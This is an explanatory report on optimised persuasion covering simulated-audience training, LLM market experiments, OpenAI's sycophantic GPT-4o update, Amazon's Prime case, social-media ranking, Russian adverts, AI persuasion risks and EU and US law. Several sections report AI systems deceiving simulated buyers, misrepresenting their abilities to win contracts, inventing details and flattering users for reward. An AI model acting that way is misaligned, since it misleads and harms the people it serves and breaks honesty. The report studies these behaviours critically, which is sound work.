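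GPT-4o-mini erred mostly by resisting arguments that had persuaded the real person, so this test does not support the idea that simulated audiences are generally easier to persuade. The test did not measure whether they believe false claims more readily. Chen and colleagues found that the models as a group gave too little weight to emotional appeals and too much to signs of credibility, such as expertise or authoritative sources. A system trained on such an audience might therefore learn to invent impressive details, whereas a human audience would have taught it to use more emotional appeals.

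### Reputation, rivals and the law

El and Zou's simulated customers saw only two pitches, chose one and never found out what they had bought. Outside the simulation, a seller who lies may get bad reviews, lose customers, face a lawsuit or be exposed by a rival. The researchers acknowledge that real users might reduce the harm, because they can draw on outside knowledge and punish false claims.

Reputation alone may not be enough. Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, simulated a market in which GPT-4o played both sellers and buyers. Buyers learned a product's quality only after paying, and could then rate the seller. With ratings as the only restraint, sellers passed off poor products as good ones. Deception fell when sellers could back a claim with a deposit that they would lose if a buyer proved it false. A seller's profit on each item was

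profit = P − C − δE

where P is the price, which depends on the advertised quality, C is the cost of what the seller actually supplies, and E is the deposit. The value of δ is 1 if a buyer successfully challenges the claim and 0 otherwise.

Suppose that a good product costs 6 to make, a poor one costs 3, and anything advertised as good sells for 10. An honest seller earns 4 and a dishonest one earns 7. With a deposit of 5, lying earns more than honesty only if buyers successfully challenge fewer than 60% of the false claims.

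This market was simulated too, but Lei and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Mehta and colleagues with human buyers. The AI sellers again advertised deceptively when only their reputation was at stake, and deposits again reduced the deception. The sellers in both experiments were pursuing profit but, unlike the models in El and Zou's study, had not been trained on buyers' reactions. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) describes a further simulation, by Ying and colleagues, in which AI agents bid for contracts and rewrote their own instructions after reflecting on the results. The agents came to misrepresent their abilities, which won them more contracts.

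None of these experiments tested how well a rival's rebuttal or the threat of prosecution would curb deception. American law already forbids deceptive selling, but a regulator would struggle to notice three extra misleading pitches in a thousand. Companies that provide models can refuse some uses. When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, OpenAI rejected the election task but accepted the sales and social media tasks. Anyone who trains an open model on their own computers can avoid such checks.

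Defenders of these experiments can reply that the pressure towards deception arises when an audience cannot check what it is told, even if the market is unrealistic. The simulated travellers could not see that their booking had failed, and the simulated customers could not see the original product description. People deciding whether to click on an advert are usually in a similar position. They may later return a product that is not as described and leave a bad review, but a system that optimises for clicks will already have recorded the click as a success.

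A simple inequality makes the condition explicit. Suppose an invented detail raises the chance of a click by g among people who cannot check it, and lowers it by l among those who can. If a share c of the audience can check it before clicking, the invention raises the click rate whenever

(1 − c)g > cl

If g and l are equal, lying is advantageous unless more than half the audience can check. The reply is therefore convincing about the direction of the pressure wherever false claims attract clicks, but the strength of that pressure depends on g, which may be small. None of these experiments measured g with real customers.

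## What company records and court cases show

Chatbots in the simulations learned to mislead invented audiences, and internal company documents show what companies did when tests on real users rewarded similar behaviour. These documents can show which metric a company was trying to raise, what its staff knew and who made the decision. They are poor evidence of how common such decisions are, because most of the documents become public only after a visible failure, a leak or a lawsuit.

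### The ChatGPT update that users preferred

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users immediately complained about its flattery. One jokingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, and the chatbot replied that it had potential. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

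OpenAI refines its models by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals. Some reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, and others whether users like it. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial alone, but had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

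A small change in weighting can have this effect. Suppose the total score for an answer is

(1 − w)P + wU

where P is the main signal, U is user feedback and w is the weight on feedback. If an honest answer scores one point more than a flattering one on P but three points less on U, the honest answer wins only while w is below 0.25. Just above that, training favours flattery, although the main signal still makes up almost three-quarters of the formula. These numbers are invented. OpenAI published neither its weights nor its test results, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the change came from the buttons.

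The tests before release did not catch the problem. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees, describes how OpenAI compared a handful of candidate models in A/B tests. Users preferred the answers of one model, which staff came to call HH, and were more likely to return to it daily, according to four employees. By then, the rate at which users returned had become an important measure at the company.

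These A/B tests were a weak check on the training because OpenAI relied partly on thumbs-up ratings for both. A model that had learned to flatter users would therefore do well in both.

The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone tried HH and said that it felt off, because it was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. But OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process, so it had only a few people's impressions to weigh against favourable numbers. It released the model because of the numbers, and later described this as the wrong call. A sycophancy test was feasible, since the rival company Anthropic had developed one in 2022.

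The model did well with test users but annoyed many people days later, for reasons that are not obvious. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* blames too much focus on short-term feedback. Users may enjoy praise in one answer but find it grating when every answer contains it. Alternatively, the people who complained may have been unusual, and the average user may have gone on liking the model. Later events give this second explanation some support. When OpenAI released the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some users said they felt they had lost a friend. Fortune (2026) reported similar protests when OpenAI prepared to retire GPT-4o in February 2026, though only 0.1% of users still chose it each day.

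If the second explanation is right, a longer A/B test would not have helped. An average can rise while a small group comes to serious harm, as happened when Williams and colleagues trained a chatbot on simulated users, 2% of whom were susceptible. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including nine who went to hospital and three who died. HH was in general use for only a few days, so it cannot be responsible for most of these cases. OpenAI replaced it with GG, a version from March that was also sycophantic but had gains in mathematics and coding that the company wanted to keep.

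The cases also do not establish how many crises the chatbot caused. OpenAI later estimated from a sample of conversations that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some of them would have been ill without ChatGPT, and the estimate has no comparison group to show how many cases, if any, ChatGPT added.

OpenAI learned of its mistake over a weekend from public complaints and its own monitoring. It changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the older version on Monday. It then promised to add tests for sycophancy, let volunteers try some models early, and treat faults such as deception or a bad personality as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. It also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

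OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to increase ChatGPT use. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, according to employees who spoke to the New York Times. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% before the end of the year.

### Amazon's clearer sign-up pages

OpenAI said it had misread its test results. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer-protection agency, accused Amazon of choosing the more confusing page after correctly interpreting its tests.

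The case concerned Prime, a subscription that then cost $14.99 a month or $139 a year. Most of the detail comes from the FTC's *Amended Complaint* (2023), which presents one side's allegations and has most of the test results blacked out in the public version. According to the FTC, Amazon judged the department that ran Prime by how many subscribers Prime had. Most new members joined through a free trial that Amazon offered while they were paying for something else. On one page that shoppers could not skip, a large orange button read "Get FREE Two-Day Shipping". Clicking it started the trial, which became a paid subscription unless the customer cancelled. To refuse, shoppers had to find a less conspicuous link, such as "No thanks, I do not want fast, free shipping".

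Researchers in a separate department, Shopping Design, found that some customers had joined without realising it. Amazon judged the department partly by how many customer "frustrations" it removed. The FTC alleges that staff pressed for clearer pages for four years.

| Year | Clearer design | Amazon's alleged response |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Tested a button reading "Start your 30-day FREE trial", a simple "No Thanks", and a price outside the small print | Ended the project because of the effect on subscriptions |
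| 2019 | Discussed making it as easy to decline Prime as to join | Allowed only changes made "while not hurting signups" |
| 2020 | Introduced a "No thanks" button, a visible price and a clearer label in September | Reversed the changes after subscriptions fell and Prime was set to miss its financial goals |
| 2021 | Considered further proposals | Made some changes after the FTC began investigating in March |

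At a meeting in September 2018, the main question was how many sign-ups Amazon was willing to lose to prevent unintended ones. The Prime and Shopping Design departments had the same test results, but the clearer page was a failure by Prime's measure and a success by Shopping Design's. Each department argued for the outcome that counted as a success by its own measure.

A 2020 memo identified a flaw in how Amazon had been interpreting its experiments. Amazon compared each new page with the existing one and counted any drop in sign-ups as a loss. Suppose the existing page signs up 100 of every 1,000 shoppers, 20 of them unknowingly, while a clearer page signs up 82, two of them unknowingly. The A/B test would show an 18% fall in sign-ups, although both pages recruit 80 willing members.

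Real falls in sign-ups could also be due to people who would have been happy with Prime but overlooked the offer once the button no longer mentioned free shipping. Amazon could distinguish them from people who would have joined unknowingly by asking new members whether they knew they had joined, or by checking whether they used the service. The FTC says Amazon did survey customers who cancelled, some of whom answered that they had never meant to sign up, and that in 2020 it estimated how many subscribers were "unaware" of their subscription. Because the figures are blacked out, the public complaint supports the direction of the effect but not its size.

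Amazon staff called the process for cancelling Prime "Iliad", after Homer's epic about a long war. From 2016 to 2023, cancelling on a computer took at least six clicks through four pages with 15 options. The FTC alleges that Amazon measured the success of these pages by the number of cancellations they prevented. Some people who started to cancel but did not finish used no Prime services for the next 30 days. An internal working group had warned that customers were leaving the process early because they believed they had already cancelled. Under that measure, these cases counted as prevented cancellations.

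Amazon employees had discussed accidental sign-ups for years before Business Insider published leaked documents about the problem in March 2022. By then the FTC had been investigating for a year and had received fewer than 9,000 documents. The FTC alleges that Amazon had steered it away from the most relevant staff, and that the agency might never have learned of the problem without the leak.

Amazon denied tricking anyone. Before the trial, it argued that people joined Prime for its benefits and that its pages were at least as clear as those of other subscription services, according to OPB's *Did Amazon trick people into paying for Prime?* (2025). PBS's *A jury will look at whether Amazon tricked customers into joining Prime* quotes its argument that misunderstandings by "a small percentage of customers" did not prove it had broken the law. The first argument is compatible with the FTC's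 case, because most members can want Prime while a minority join by accident. If Amazon's comparison with other services is accurate, such page designs are widespread, but Amazon had an interest in making that comparison.

On 17 September 2025 the judge ruled that Amazon had broken the law by taking customers' billing details before disclosing all the important terms, according to the order reproduced in OpenClassActions' *Amazon FTC Settlement Information*. A jury trial began five days later, and the two sides settled on the fourth day, according to Goodwin's *FTC Settles with Amazon over Enrollment and Cancellation Processes for Prime Memberships* (2025). So the jury never decided whether Amazon had knowingly misled people. Amazon and its executives admitted no guilt, as Axios' *Amazon reaches $2.5 billion settlement over FTC's Prime lawsuit* (2025) notes.

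Amazon agreed to pay a civil penalty of $1 billion and refunds of $1.5 billion. It also has to provide a clear button for declining Prime, state the price and renewal terms prominently, and let people cancel as easily as they joined. The FTC estimated that unwanted enrolment or delayed cancellation had affected 35 million people. The FTC's lawyer had told the jury in an opening statement, which is not evidence, that Amazon's own estimate was more than 35 million "nonconsensual" enrolments, according to a Law360 report cited in Katten's *FTC's Landmark $2.5 Billion Amazon Settlement*. The FTC's estimate counts people and includes delayed cancellations, while the one its lawyer described counts only enrolments. Divided among 35 million people, the refunds would average about $43 each, a little less than three monthly fees. The whole settlement is about a tenth of Prime's annual fee revenue,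 which the FTC put at $25 billion.

Amazon's tests seem to have measured what the company wanted to know. They counted subscriptions, which were close to its actual goal, and random assignment gave a fair estimate of how many each page produced. The alleged harm came from that goal, which made no distinction between customers who joined by accident and those who chose to. According to the FTC, executives rejected the clearer pages at meetings, and the memos from those meetings became the core of its case. A bandit algorithm rewarded for sign-ups would have moved traffic away from the clearer pages automatically, without producing such memos.

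### Ranking posts by reactions

Social media companies mostly optimise which posts people see and leave the wording to others. But people who write posts soon learn which kinds spread, so the ranking formula also influences what they write.

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook would favour posts that led to "meaningful social interactions", especially between friends and family. The Wall Street Journal published the formula for scoring these interactions in September 2021, using internal documents that a former employee, Frances Haugen, had copied. Before adjustments for how closely people were connected, a like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a simple reshare five, and a substantial comment 30, so four substantial comments in an argument could outweigh 100 likes.

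According to the Journal, Facebook's researchers warned that reshared posts contained a disproportionate amount of misinformation and hostility. Political parties in Europe told the company that they had shifted towards negative messages because those now spread further. Staff proposed reducing the advantage of posts likely to pass through long chains of reshares. Zuckerberg accepted this for political and health posts, but resisted extending it to other subjects if it would mean much less interaction.

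Facebook replied that a ranking change was not the source of the world's divisions, and that partisan divisions in America had been growing for decades before social media. This is a fair answer to the claim that the formula created polarisation, but it does not address the narrower charge that the formula rewarded hostile posts and that employees had told their managers so. The documents are good evidence of what staff believed, and weaker evidence of how large the effect was. A party official's explanation for a negative campaign may also be partly an excuse.

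In an outside audit of Twitter published in *PNAS Nexus* in 2025, Smitha Milli and colleagues compared the tweets that the platform's engagement-based algorithm chose for each participant with the latest tweets from accounts that person followed. Participants rated both sets. The algorithm's selection contained more anger and more hostility towards political opponents, and participants said its political tweets made them feel worse about the other side. They slightly preferred the algorithm's selection overall, but did not prefer its political tweets.

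This result would be expected if people react on impulse to posts they would not choose on reflection. It is also stronger evidence than a leaked memo, because the researchers fixed their plan in advance and each participant judged both kinds of feed. However, participants may have said they dislike political hostility because that is the respectable answer, and feeling worse about opponents just after reading a tweet does not show a lasting change of opinion. The audit also covers only one platform in early 2023.

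Milli and colleagues then examined what would happen if the platform ranked tweets by what users said they wanted. This ranking reduced anger and hostility, but it might also have shown people fewer views from the other side.

### Russian adverts with clicks but no opinions

The Internet Research Agency was a Russian organisation with links to the Kremlin that posed as American activists online. Between June 2015 and August 2017 it bought about 3,500 adverts on Facebook for roughly $100,000. The adverts were discovered after American investigators began examining Russian interference in the 2016 election and social media companies searched their own records. Members of Congress published them in May 2018, along with what they cost and how often they were shown and clicked.

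Dutt, Deb and Ferrara (2018), in *Senator, We Sell Ads*, analysed the 2,600 adverts that at least one person had seen. They called an advert "more effective" if its click-through rate was above the median of 10.24%. That median is about 60 times the rate of the better museum advert in Trento. One likely reason is that many of the adverts were targeted by interest, so they reached people who already cared about the subject. If someone clicks on an advert about police violence because they are already angry about it, the click doesn't show that the advert changed their mind.

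The researchers sorted the adverts into 21 topics. The results for four of them show how much the verdict depends on the measure.

| Topic | Adverts | Showings | Click-through rate | Cost per 1,000 showings (roubles) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic community | 186 | 5.9 million | 12.0% | 28 |
| Black Lives Matter | 1,206 | 19.3 million | 9.6% | 94 |
| Conservative | 116 | 2.8 million | 7.7% | 300 |
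| Anti-immigration | 71 | 0.4 million | 13.8% | 691 |

The anti-immigration adverts had the third-highest click rate of all the topics. Dutt and colleagues ranked topics by cost per thousand showings, and placed these adverts last because they cost the most.

Two studies of the same collection of adverts disagree about tone. Dutt and colleagues found that the adverts with higher click rates were less positive, while Silva, Giovanini and colleagues, in *What Makes Disinformation Ads Engaging?*, found that positive adverts were more engaging. The second study measured engagement by the number of clicks, which depends heavily on how often an advert appeared. Spending and the length of time an advert ran were among its best predictors. The difference between click rates and click counts may explain the disagreement, and neither measures persuasion.

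According to Silva and colleagues, the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service, judged its disinformation by whether the target country changed its policies to the Soviet Union's benefit. It also looked at how much attention and public discussion a story attracted, which platforms now call engagement. The published adverts come only with engagement figures, with no survey of the people who saw them and no comparison group of people who did not. The agency's own deliberations are also missing, so the click figures do not show whether its staff used them to write the next advert.

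The adverts are some evidence of the agency's intent. It paid for messages on both sides of several disputes, including for and against immigration and for and against Muslims. Dutt and colleagues conclude that it wanted to divide Americans rather than sway the election. But the adverts don't rule out an attempt to sway the election, since a campaign can pursue both aims. According to Silva and colleagues' summary, American investigators found that the agency also wanted to damage Hillary Clinton's chances and help Donald Trump.

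The Russian adverts that Dutt and colleagues linked to one political side were shown about 40 million times. In their simulations of Senate campaigns, Hewitt and colleagues assumed that an average advert shifts the vote by about 0.015 percentage points outside a survey. If every showing of a Russian advert had done as much, the total would be around 6,000 votes nationwide. The true figure could well be lower, because many of the adverts concerned social issues instead of candidates and some ran after the election. But this rough calculation covers only paid adverts, a minor part of the agency's activity on social media, and it does not measure hostility between Americans.

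## Arguments about optimised persuasion at scale, and the proposed safeguards

The Russian agency relied on people to write its adverts and bought only about 3,500 of them in two years. Several researchers argue that influence will become a much larger problem once software can do such work continuously and at almost no cost.

### Barnes's argument

The AI safety researcher Beth Barnes set out an early version of this argument in *Risks from AI persuasion* (2021). It has four steps:

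1. Persuasion is easy to train, because a system finds out within minutes whether an attempt worked. Barnes calculated that $100 million would pay people $20 an hour for 30 million ten-minute chats, after which they would report their opinions.
2. Many organisations would pay for it. Advertisers spent roughly $400 billion online in 2020, and Barnes put worldwide spending on propaganda at perhaps tens of billions.
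3. It can arise without anyone wanting it. A company that trains an assistant on customers' ratings will tend to get one that tells people what they want to hear. Asking people whether an explanation convinced them is much easier than finding an expert to check it.
4. Movements that spread themselves aggressively would then keep more of their followers, whatever the merits of their ideas. In the extreme case, society could split into isolated groups that cannot cooperate, or settle into lasting authoritarian rule.

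Barnes had serious doubts about the first step. The opinions people report just after a conversation are a poor training signal, because they may not last and people may not act on them. Humans also evolved among manipulators, so a stranger should find few easy ways to exploit people. The propaganda studies Barnes found showed small effects, such as one or two percentage points of vote share. Only about 5% of Americans switched between leaning Republican and leaning Democratic from 2011 to 2017.

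She replies that this evidence mostly concerns brief contact. Friends and partners probably influence people far more, and although no campaign can supply every voter with a charismatic friend, software might be able to. An assistant that is reliably right about things its user can check, such as train times, could earn trust on questions the user cannot check.

Barnes gave a 30% chance that such an assistant would be feasible at least a year before AI could carry out long-term strategic plans, and the same chance for a companion as influential as an opinionated partner. She gave a 15% chance for a system that could become the most trusted source for half the people who talked to it, even after a warning that it might lie. She called these numbers "very made-up" and thought the whole threat was about a tenth as large as the more standard danger of AI systems seeking power for themselves.

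### Five years later

Barnes also described how the world might look five years later, and those years have now passed. In her middle scenario, companies improve their assistants with user feedback, and the assistants learn to argue for whatever the user already believes. The flattering ChatGPT update of April 2025 came close to this, but users complained and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

Training on people's immediate answers has also worked. Hackenburg and colleagues trained their reward model on about one five-hundredth as many conversations as Barnes had imagined, and it still made open-source chatbots more persuasive. Part of the effect lasted at least a month, so the immediate answers overstated the lasting change but were still informative. Barnes was also right to doubt that persuasion would carry over to action, since the chatbots that changed the most opinions did not collect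 the most signatures.

Barnes was less accurate about technique. She guessed that persuading most people would depend more on rhetorical flourish, fake empathy and a show of belonging to the right group than on careful argument. In the experiments, facts worked better than stories or moral appeals. She also expected detailed knowledge of a person's beliefs to help, but personal information made little difference. The evidence on personal information is mixed, though. *Sophistry on steroids* (McKenna, 2025) describes an experiment by Salvi and colleagues in which GPT-4 was as persuasive as a human opponent in a debate, and significantly more persuasive when it knew basic facts such as the person's age and politics.

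Her central claim, about long relationships, is largely untested. The closest test, an eight-week trial by Velez and colleagues, found almost no effect, but its chatbot was restrained and not designed to form a bond with users. The protests when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o suggest that people become attached to chatbots, but they are not evidence that the attachment changes people's politics.

One reader replied to Barnes that the danger did not depend on companions. In that reader's scenario, propaganda made with the AI tools of 2025 would be twice as effective as propaganda in 2020, and censorship would cost a hundredth as much. Most published gains from optimisation are much smaller than a doubling, and many are gains in clicks or opens.

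### Who supplies the arguments

McKenna doubts that AI will ever be far more persuasive than people, and worries instead about how many arguments it can produce and who controls them. Most disputes have good arguments on several sides, and people rely on the media, universities and each other for a fair sample of them. Even if every argument an AI system produced were honest and reasonable, a company with a leading model could skew that sample by producing a huge number of arguments for one side within minutes. McKenna names only five companies that operate at this level, so a few firms could decide which arguments the public sees.

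This overstates how hard it is to enter the market. A sender doesn't need to own a leading model, since a reward model can make a small open-source one about as persuasive. A platform's records of what has worked and its access to an audience are much harder to copy. Meta has both, and it also decides who sees each advert. McKenna's worry therefore applies better to the platforms that deliver arguments than to the companies that build models, and the problem adds to the advantage that testing already gives rich campaigns.

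Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, describe how senders could hide behind "swarms" of AI-run accounts that keep consistent identities, work towards a shared goal and adapt to people's reactions with little human supervision. Given enough feedback, a swarm might run "millions of micro-A/B tests" and spread the winning versions faster than any human team could. *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026), which applies the idea to Africa, distinguishes swarms that only adapt their messages and targets from more autonomous ones that also revise their intermediate goals.

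The audience limits such testing because software can write posts much faster than people can react to them. A swarm whose posts got ten million views a day could finish only about 40 tests daily if each had to distinguish a reaction rate of 3.1% from one of 3.3%. It could finish about 2,000 if it looked only for large differences, such as 1% against 2%. In both cases, the tests would measure engagement rather than opinion.

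A swarm could influence people even if it didn't test its messages well. People judge what is normal partly by what others seem to think, so thousands of accounts that seem independent could create a false impression of agreement. Schroeder and colleagues say this risk depends on how platforms are designed and what they reward.

### The case for expecting little harm

There are good reasons to think that optimised persuasion at scale will change few minds. McKenna cites research by the cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier and others, who argue that people routinely look for signs that a speaker is untrustworthy or does not have their interests at heart. Consistent with this, users in the trial by Velez and colleagues distrusted the secretly persuasive chatbot.

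The large field experiments of 2020 also suggest this, since neither adding political adverts nor removing them had a clear overall effect. Schroeder and colleagues cite a study of the Russian agency's 2016 Twitter campaign in which 1% of users saw 70% of the content, with no detectable effect on opinions or turnout. They attribute these results to the cost and slowness of human operators, which AI would reduce. But faster testing wouldn't necessarily bring more of the content to the other 99% of users.

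Optimisation may also win few extra votes, because the average advert has a small effect. If that effect is as small as Hewitt and colleagues assumed in their simulations, and perfect testing found an advert that was 80% better, the sender would gain about one extra vote per 8,000 showings. An opponent who tested equally well would cancel much of that gain. Barnes herself noted that people who worry about a decline in public reasoning have usually been wrong, and suggested demanding stronger evidence for such claims.

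This is a convincing reply to the prediction that better-tested adverts will routinely decide elections, but it is much less reassuring about commerce. Vigilance protects people who notice that someone is trying to influence them, whereas a shopper who joins Prime while trying to get free delivery is not presented with a claim to question. Small average effects can also hide serious harm to a few people. The long trials tested adverts and a deliberately restrained chatbot, and none tested an assistant that someone had relied on for years.

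### Testing the safeguards

Few safeguards deal with both a misleading metric and a harmful success.

| Safeguard | Misleading metric | Harmful success |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run control group | Strong | Works only if someone measures the harm |
| Secondary metrics that can veto a winner | Partial | Partial |
| Truthfulness checks in the reward | Weak | Strong against false claims only |
| Limits on optimisation | Strong | Weak |
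| Outside access to test records | Strong | Strong, if good records exist |

A long-run control group is a random set of people who do not receive the optimised messages for a year or more. It can reveal slow damage. Facebook, for example, saw activity fall only after two years without its signals for clickbait and other aspects of quality. A control group can also reveal rare harms. With a million people in the group and many more outside it, a company could reliably detect a rise in a serious harm from 0.05% to 0.06% of users. However, such groups are impractical for small senders, and a fraudster would use one only to measure how well the fraud works.

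Veto metrics stop a variant that wins on clicks but does badly on something else, such as complaints or refunds. They are hard to set up well. If a company checks 20 unrelated metrics and vetoes any variant that is "significantly" worse on one of them, with a 5% chance of a false alarm each time, it will reject 64% of harmless variants. A looser rule lets more harmful variants through, and a large search increases the number that pass. If the checks catch a harmful variant 80% of the time, about 20 of every 100 harmful variants tried will pass.

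A veto also needs someone with the authority to use it, which Amazon's Shopping Design department apparently lacked.

Truthfulness checks lower a message's score if it makes unsupported claims. Their effect on persuasion seems to vary. They removed most of the predicted gain in clicks from Microsoft's search adverts, but would probably make political chatbots only slightly less persuasive. The penalty must be large enough to make up for the claims the checker misses. If an invented detail adds one point to a message's score and the checker catches 60% of such details, the penalty for each one caught must exceed 1.67 points. Training will then favour the kinds of invention the checker tends to miss.

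People also disagree about what is true. McKenna gives the example of a health agency that uses AI to promote a new vaccine. People who distrust the vaccine would see this as propaganda. Barnes hoped that independent groups could certify some AI systems as truthful, with standards cautious enough for most people to accept. But such a checker would pass an accurate but misleading message, such as a button that offers free delivery without mentioning the subscription.

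Developers can limit optimisation by penalising drift from ordinary text, capping the number of variants, or stopping training early. These limits reduce performance less than one might expect. The best of 20 variants is expected to score nearly 60% as high as the best of a thousand, and the smaller search is far less likely to include a rare piece of clickbait. But a limit does not help if the harmful design is among the first few variants, as it may be when people already know what works. Barnes went further and recommended that AI laboratories refuse customers who want to use their models for persuasion, whereas advertising platforms have made persuasion one of their main products.

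Outsiders with access to test records could check what a company measured and what it did with the results. The records need to show what the system was rewarded for, which variants it tried and which it dropped, because an automated search may leave no other trace. Schroeder and colleagues want platforms to give independent researchers access in a way that protects users' privacy. They also want a network of research groups to collect evidence of covert campaigns, and they warn that governments could use badly designed rules to punish particular platforms. People running covert campaigns will not hand over their records, so researchers would have to rely on platforms to detect the campaigns.

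Schroeder and colleagues also suggest that leading AI laboratories submit their models to standard tests of persuasiveness. These tests could miss what others do with a model after its release, such as adding a reward model.

### The law in December 2026

The main European and American rules differ in whom they cover and in what a regulator has to prove.

| Rule | Status | Covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
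| EU AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | In force | AI systems that manipulate or deceive | Requires significant harm |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 25 | In force | Interfaces of online platforms | Excludes practices covered by consumer or data protection law |
| EU political advertising regulation | In force | Labels and targeting | Does not restrict testing of wording |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Proposed | Anyone selling to consumers online | Does not cover political persuasion |
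| US Federal Trade Commission Act and online subscription law | In force | Commercial practices | Civil penalties usually require proof of knowledge |

Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique aims to distort people's behaviour, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and this must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In its guidelines on the article, the European Commission excludes lawful persuasion and says that authorities should interpret the bans narrowly.

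Article 25 of the Digital Services Act forbids online platforms from designing interfaces that deceive or manipulate their users. *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026), from the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, explains that the article does not apply to practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection. It therefore has little role in ordinary selling.

The EU's political advertising rules, Regulation 2024/900, have applied in full since October 2025. They require political adverts to carry labels that identify who paid for them. Advertisers may use personal data to target these adverts online only if they collected the data from the person concerned and that person explicitly agreed to this use. They may not profile people using sensitive data such as religion or political opinions. The rules still allow a campaign to test a thousand wordings on a random audience.

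The Commission published its proposal for a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. Article 10 would forbid any trader to run an online interface that is "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers". The ban would come with a blacklist of designs, which the Commission could extend without a new law. In some cross-border cases, the Commission could fine companies up to 6% of worldwide turnover. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have not yet taken positions, and the rules would not apply until a year after entering into force.

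The proposal also makes clear that continuing to use a service counts as a consumer decision, according to Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The rules could therefore cover designs that prolong a visit even if nobody buys anything. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026) point out in *From Buzzword to Legal Category* that this proposal and another on child safety are the first EU legislative texts to include "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

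The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the measures could prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year (about €30 per EU resident), including lost time. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*, welcomes much of the proposal but argues that it still leaves too much of the work to users. The industry association CCIA objects in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026) that the proposal duplicates existing law. The objection has some force for large platforms, but Article 10 would also cover ordinary online shops, which the Digital Services Act leaves out.

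The Commission's preferred option had included a general ban on personalised adverts that exploit people's vulnerabilities, but according to EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, the proposed article on such adverts covers only minors and the use of sensitive data. The article might therefore not cover a system that learns from people's behaviour which adults are easily pressured.

In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission Act forbids deceptive and unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes substantial injury that consumers cannot reasonably avoid and that is not outweighed by the practice's benefits. The Restore Online Shoppers' Confidence Act requires companies selling subscriptions online to disclose the important terms before taking billing details, get informed consent and provide a simple way to cancel. These laws apply to commerce but not to political argument.

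### Designs that nobody chose

Suppose a bandit algorithm rewarded for sign-ups tries a thousand pages and selects one that many shoppers misread. Nobody at the company wanted to mislead anyone, and nobody knows why the page does so well. A rule that required an intention to deceive would not cover this case.

The AI Act refers to "purposefully" manipulative techniques, but the Commission's guidelines in principle also cover systems that learn to manipulate without anyone intending it, for example because reinforcement learning rewards them for gaming human feedback. The guidelines make an exception for incidental manipulation if the provider has taken suitable precautions. If a search keeps returning to a confusing page because the page gets sign-ups, the manipulation is hard to call incidental. However, the guidelines are not binding, and a court might give "purposefully" its ordinary meaning.

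Even on the Commission's reading, the ban would probably not cover the confusing page. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* concludes that the ban does not require an intention to manipulate, but that its conditions set a high threshold. An unwanted subscription at $14.99 a month may not count as significant harm to the subscriber. The ban also covers only AI systems, so it might not apply if staff had found the same page with an ordinary A/B test.

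Article 10 of the proposed Digital Fairness Act suits optimised persuasion better, because it concerns an interface's likely effect on consumers. The blacklist alone would be easy to get around. If it banned countdown timers, an automated search might settle on a warning that only two items were left, without anyone telling it to look for a loophole. The general prohibition would still apply to the new design, but a regulator would have to show that the design was likely to mislead people.

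American law can also apply to the page without proof of intent, since a practice can be deceptive or unfair whatever the company meant by it. But to obtain civil penalties, the Federal Trade Commission generally has to show that the company knew, or should have known, that it was breaking the law. This gives companies a reason to avoid finding out whether their pages break the law. The agency used Amazon's own research on accidental sign-ups against the company. A company that let an algorithm choose the page and never asked its customers anything would leave much less evidence.

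A regulator could remove this advantage by requiring companies that automate such choices to check whether people understood what they agreed to. The check can be inexpensive. If 20% of the people who joined through one page did so unknowingly, compared with 2% for another page, a survey of about 50 members from each would usually reveal the difference.
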